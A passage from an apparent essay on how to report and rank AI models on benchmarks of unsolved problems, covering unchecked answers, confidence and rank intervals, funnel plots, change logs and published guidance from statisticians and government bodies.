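| o3-pro | 500 | 75 | 46 | 4 | 4 to 33 | 0.22% to 9.1% | 1 | Sept 2025 |
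| o4-mini | 500 | 25 | 14 | 2 | 2 to 13 | 0.05% to 4.4% | 1 | Sept 2025 |

The lower number in the "possible solutions" column counts every unchecked passing answer as wrong, and the higher number counts them all as right. The interval runs from the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for the lower number to the upper limit for the higher one, so it allows for missing verdicts as well as chance. If it ignored the missing verdicts, o3-pro's interval would end at 2.0% instead of 9.1%. Both columns assume that every answer the validator rejected is wrong, which is probably not quite true.

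### What each column is for

The number of questions each model attempted shows whether the solve counts are comparable. UQ lists K2-Think's score as 0 out of 500, but the validator results cover only 498 of the model's answers. Two missing answers hardly matter out of 500, but they would matter much more in First Proof's third batch, which had only ten problems. One system declined half of them.

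GPT-5 has the most answers that passed the validator, with 88, but the next column shows that nobody outside the project can tell how many of those answers people have checked. Without that column, readers could easily conclude that GPT-5 is the best model. The column also shows that, although neither model has a verified solution, GPT-4o has no passing answers left to check, while GPT-5 may have dozens.

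Verified solutions are the only results that people have confirmed. By that count, o3-pro leads Gemini 2.5 Pro four to three, but Gemini could have as many as 18, so the range of possible solutions shows readers that the lead isn't final. The interval shows them that a model might solve a different share of a new set of questions.

All ten models are in the same tier because the data aren't enough to rank any one above another. The date matters because reviewers have had more time to check some models' answers than others.

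The table gives counts as well as percentages, partly so that readers can catch mistakes. Nie and colleagues' own table lists o3-pro as passing the validator on 3 of the 25 "diamond" questions, which is 12%, but gives the rate as 4.0%.

An accurate summary of the UQ results would say that, by June 2026, people had confirmed AI answers to ten of the 500 questions, from five of the ten models, and that many other answers were still unchecked. It would also say that the results do not show which model is best.

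Researchers can also truthfully report that o3-pro has the most verified solutions. That statement describes the record so far, but a headline writer could easily turn it into a claim about ability, so the sentence about which model is best should stay next to it.

### Shared ranks and missing ranks

Models with equal solve counts should share a rank, but on UQ's leaderboard they don't. RULER, the report format Xu and colleagues propose in *SOTA or Luck?*, handles ties better. It gives the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, the same rank of "1–2", and it always puts models with equal scores in the same tier. On UQ, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, with one solution each, would both be ranked "4–5".

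Shared ranks fix the ties but still put o3-pro above Gemini 2.5 Pro because of one solution. A leaderboard should therefore rank one model above another only when the data separate them. With ten models and a correction for the number of comparisons, this requires one model to have at least nine wins and no losses against the other. Until then, every model on UQ has a rank interval from first to tenth, and a numbered list would add no information to the solve counts.

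RULER reports each system's rank, score, correction for luck, rank interval and tier. Publishing the interval as well as the tier is sensible because tiers have sharp cutoffs. On SWE-bench Verified, the rank intervals of all the top-tier systems include sixth place. A system whose interval began at seventh would be in the second tier, even though the third-placed system could also be seventh. Readers who saw only the tiers might think the data separated those two systems. Xu and colleagues stress that a tier means its members' order is unresolved, not that they are equally good.

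Neuhof and Benjamini point out that their rank intervals are valid for each model taken separately, which is not enough to support picking out a model after seeing the ranking. A reader can rely on the stated 95% when looking up a model they already use, but not when looking up whichever model came first.

RULER does not account for unchecked answers. It treats the recorded answers and verdicts as fixed, and Xu and colleagues note that new answers or a second round of judging would add variation that they do not measure. They also want RULER's results published next to the ordinary ranking. That works for a benchmark on which the best systems solve 79% of the tasks, but on UQ the ordinary ranking is misleading.

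### Scores and other solutions

An organiser should fix the budget, the tools and the number of attempts before running any model. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures at a cost of $405, over the $300 limit. If the organiser had been free to raise the limit after seeing this, they could have counted the disproof and raised Astra's score. The new limit might have been just as reasonable, but the organiser would have chosen it because of the result.

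The disproof is still a mathematical result and worth reporting. Epoch AI put it in a second table, with Astra's other attempts, their costs and the number that failed. Above the table, Epoch AI states that the attempts "are not a FrontierMath Erdős score", and it repeats the warning below. Epoch AI says it published them because any solution to one of these problems is interesting however the model obtained it, and because repeated attempts show how much the outcome varies.

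A list of notable solutions also needs a record of which models were tried. FrontierMath: Open Problems has lacked one since Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts. One line per model would be enough, giving the number of problems attempted, the number of attempts at each, and the budget.

Organisers should also publish each model's result on every question, because readers can't make a paired comparison from totals alone. With these results for *OEIS Open*, readers could test whether Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is statistically significant.

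### Dates, asterisks and change logs

Nie and colleagues date their column of human verdicts 22 September 2025 and mark it with an asterisk. In the note, they explain that few experts were available and that the checked answers are "biased toward wrong answers". They report o3-pro's score as 4 out of 46, where 46 is the number of answers checked.

Much of this was missing from the live leaderboard in June 2026. It kept the asterisks but not the date or the explanation. The score for o3-pro had become 4 out of 500, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had gone from 3 out of 10 to 3 out of 500. Both ways of scoring are legitimate, but they measure different things, and only the earlier one shows how little people have checked.

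Epoch AI's change log for FrontierMath: Open Problems is the best example of record-keeping among these benchmarks. Each entry has a date, and most give a reason. When Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, it also named the evidence that would change the verdict, which is much more useful than the label "provisional" alone.

But it's hard to reconstruct an old score from the log. When Epoch AI introduced the "human + AI" label in September 2026, it wrote only that it had updated "several problems". A reader who had noted the number of AI solutions in August couldn't tell from the entry which ones had changed. In each entry, organisers should name the problems affected and give every model's count before and after. They should also keep old versions of the table online so that anyone who cited one can find it again.

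### Advice from statisticians and governments

Published advice on reporting AI results covers only some of these rules. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which brought several standard methods to a wide audience of AI researchers, recommends giving a standard error with every score and enlarging it when questions are related. It also recommends comparing models question by question and calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs. The last two recommendations suit unsolved questions well, but the first fails on them because Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem and shrink to zero for a model with no solutions.

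The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and was open for comment until 31 March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. NIST also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

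The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They run each task five times because two models with the same average can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, while the other fails different ones on each run. At up to $300 per question, one pass through the 68 Erdős conjectures could cost $20,400 per model, and five could cost $102,000. Any refereeing by people would also multiply. A cheaper compromise is to repeat only the successful attempts and publish the results next to the score, without changing it. This would show whether a solution was a fluke, but it would not identify questions the model failed by chance.

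A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in population accuracy, so a report should state which one its intervals describe. The intervals in the rebuilt UQ table describe population accuracy. UQ can't provide intervals for benchmark accuracy because each model gave only one answer per question, which makes it impossible to measure how much a model's results vary between attempts.

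NIST also recommends a family of statistical models that estimate question difficulty along with the ability of the AI systems. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. It would probably not help on UQ, because 490 of its 500 questions have no confirmed answer from any model, so estimates of their relative difficulty would come almost entirely from the method's assumptions.

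The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test AI, and its ten members include the UK, Japan and the European Union. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for independent evaluators that builds on NIST's guide and still linked to the January draft. The network asks evaluators to consider whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect a difference. They should also document every change to their procedure, with the reason and the effect, and compare automatic grading with human verdicts on a representative sample. The network warns that benchmarks that are too hard are not useful for comparing models, and UQ is currently too hard in this sense. The guidance covers neither the interpretation of results nor assessments that need expert graders.

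*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson method. The post explains that if a second model gets 87 right, the intervals overlap and there may be no statistical reason to think it is better.

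The conclusion is correct for 83 and 87, but checking whether intervals overlap is a poor general test. A model with 89 right answers would have an interval from 81% to 94%, which also overlaps the first model's. If it got every question right that the first model did, plus six more, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.031. A reader who only compared intervals would miss this difference.

ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationships with AI developers. Epoch AI does this on the page for FrontierMath: Open Problems. It states that OpenAI is the only buyer of the checking programs so far and that OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath, but that Epoch AI alone owns the newer benchmark.

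ISED's proposal that evaluators keep a large part of each test secret, so that developers can't train models on it, doesn't suit unsolved questions. A benchmark such as UQ needs people outside the project to read the questions and check the answers. It makes more sense to record when each answer became public, since the answers are what could leak into training.

Another standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers reports on dangerous capabilities. It is a checklist for AI developers, drawn up with the help of 23 experts, of the details outsiders need to assess a developer's tests. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), the current version, version 1, focuses on chemical and biological benchmarks. The checklist helps readers judge what one company reports about one model, which is a different task from ranking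 models from several companies.

Most of this advice is for benchmarks where software grades every answer. It helps little with the main problem on UQ, where a model may score zero because nobody has checked its answers.

### League tables and funnel plots

Statisticians faced a similar problem when governments began to publish rankings of schools and hospitals. In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued that a fair comparison has to allow for chance and for differences between the pupils or patients each institution takes in. They calculated intervals for the ranks themselves and found many were very wide. On an AI leaderboard, the nearest equivalent of a school's intake is the budget and software each model had.

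Ranks can be unreliable even when the institutions being ranked really differ. In 1998, Clare Marshall and David Spiegelhalter studied 52 British fertility clinics and found substantial differences in their success rates, but concluded that the clinics' ranks were extremely unreliable, especially those of the smaller clinics. The same could be true of the ranks on UQ, even if some models really are much better than others.

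In 2009, George Leckie and Goldstein also pointed out that parents use school league tables to choose a school, but their children will sit their exams several years after the results in the table. When they allowed for the uncertainty of predicting that far ahead, they could separate very few schools from one another. People choosing an AI model also care about how it will do in the future, on a question that isn't on the list.

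In 2005, Spiegelhalter recommended using funnel plots to compare institutions. Each institution is a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. A line marks the overall average, and curves on either side show how far an average institution's rate would differ from it by chance. The curves are far apart on the left, where there are few cases, and close together on the right, which gives the plot its name. Institutions outside the curves deserve a closer look, but the plot does not rank institutions.

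By September 2025, people had checked 106 answers on UQ and found 11 correct, an average of 10.4%. The next table shows 95% limits around that average for the five models with a verified solution.

| Model | Answers checked | Right answers | Right answers needed to be above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) |
| o4-mini | 14 | 2 (14%) | 5 (36%) |
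| o3 | 25 | 1 (4%) | 7 (28%) |
| o3-pro | 46 | 4 (9%) | 10 (22%) |

None of the models is above the limit, including Gemini at 30%. All eight original models attempted the same 500 questions, so if we use solve counts instead, the funnel reduces to a single pair of limits. A model would need five solutions to be above the upper limit, and o3-pro has four.

Funnel plots allow only for chance, but the checked answers on UQ were not a random sample. A reader may also conclude that all the models inside the plot's limits are equally good, when there may be too little data to tell them apart.

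### Provisional figures

Official statisticians often publish numbers they expect to revise. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics marks its latest monthly job figures as preliminary because some employers have not yet responded to its survey. It normally revises each figure in the following two months as more responses arrive, and reports in each release how much the earlier months have changed. Users can look up past revisions to see how much early figures tend to change.

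UQ could label its results in the same way, but it has no comparable timetable. The Bureau's missing responses mostly arrive within weeks, whereas the original models' solve counts on UQ did not change in nine months. In practice, readers will treat a ranking that stays provisional for years as final. A useful label would give the number of unchecked answers and the date of the next planned review. If the organisers can't commit to a review, they should say so.

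British statisticians label figures whose methods are still being tested "official statistics in development" (called "experimental statistics" until 2023). This label may suit UQ's results better than "preliminary", because more verdicts alone would not settle how to treat partial answers or which answers to check first.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

Organisers may worry that admitting so much uncertainty will make readers distrust the benchmark. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, a total of 5,780 people read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the number and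 its source. Verbal statements, such as that the true figure might be higher or lower, caused most of the drop, while numerical ranges had little or no negative effect.

The experiments support writing "4 to 33" in a column instead of relying on an asterisk. But their ranges were much narrower relative to the number than UQ's, so readers might react more strongly to a range of 0 to 88.

Readers can notice error bars and still misjudge what they mean. Sarah Belia and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to move two averages with error bars until the difference was just statistically significant (*Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, 2005). The 473 responses showed severe misconceptions. Many of the researchers did not properly distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals, which are about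 twice as long, or recognise that paired measurements need a different comparison. If published scientists can't reliably compare two error bars by eye, a leaderboard should state which models the data distinguish rather than leave visitors to work it out.

The kind of interval also affects how readers judge a result. In a 2020 study, Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman showed people the results of a fictional treatment. Some saw confidence intervals for the average outcome, and others saw wider intervals for individual outcomes. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment.

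A leaderboard could likewise show how many questions each model would be expected to solve in a new set of 500. A simple Bayesian calculation that counts unchecked answers as wrong gives 95% ranges of 0 to 12 for o3-pro, 0 to 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0 to 5 for Claude Opus 4. These ranges make it obvious that another set of questions could easily reverse the order. None of the three studies tested AI leaderboards, so a useful next study would show readers several versions of the UQ table and ask which model they would choose and how confident they are.

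### Whether to publish a ranking early

Organisers could avoid some of these problems by not ranking models until they have solved enough questions. The argument for waiting is that an early ranking mostly reflects luck, and that people remember positions longer than caveats. A ranking also affects which answers get checked, because a developer whose model is one solution behind has a good reason to recruit experts to check its model's answers. The model would then rise because more of its answers had verdicts.

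Supporters of early publication can reply that readers will rank the models anyway, as Nature did with two tied systems in First Proof's second batch. Others will summarise the results carelessly if the organisers don't provide a careful summary themselves. A public ranking may also attract attention, which could help UQ because it depends on volunteers to check its answers.

So far there is little evidence that rankings bring in reviewers. UQ has had a public leaderboard since its launch, yet its total was still ten solved questions in June 2026. Reviewers may also have rejected other answers, and there might have been even fewer reviews without a leaderboard. But the incentives that Nie and colleagues describe don't require a ranking of models. They are badges for active reviewers, public credit for people who verify answers to their own questions, and the chance for students to learn from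 finding mistakes. Showing how many answers in each subject are unchecked would probably do more to attract specialists than showing o3-pro's rank.

Organisers can give both sides most of what they want by publishing the full table immediately, without positions and with a statement that the order is unsettled. Readers can still sort the table by solve count themselves. Organisers should also announce in advance the condition for adding positions. A reasonable condition is that two models get different positions only if the sign test, corrected for multiple comparisons, would still separate them if all of the lower model's unchecked passing answers were correct.

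This condition would give developers a reason to want their rivals' answers checked as well as their own. Claude Opus 4 has four unchecked passing answers. As long as all four could be right, o3-pro would need 18 verified solutions to rank above it, assuming the two models solved different questions. If experts checked the four and found them all wrong, o3-pro would need only nine.
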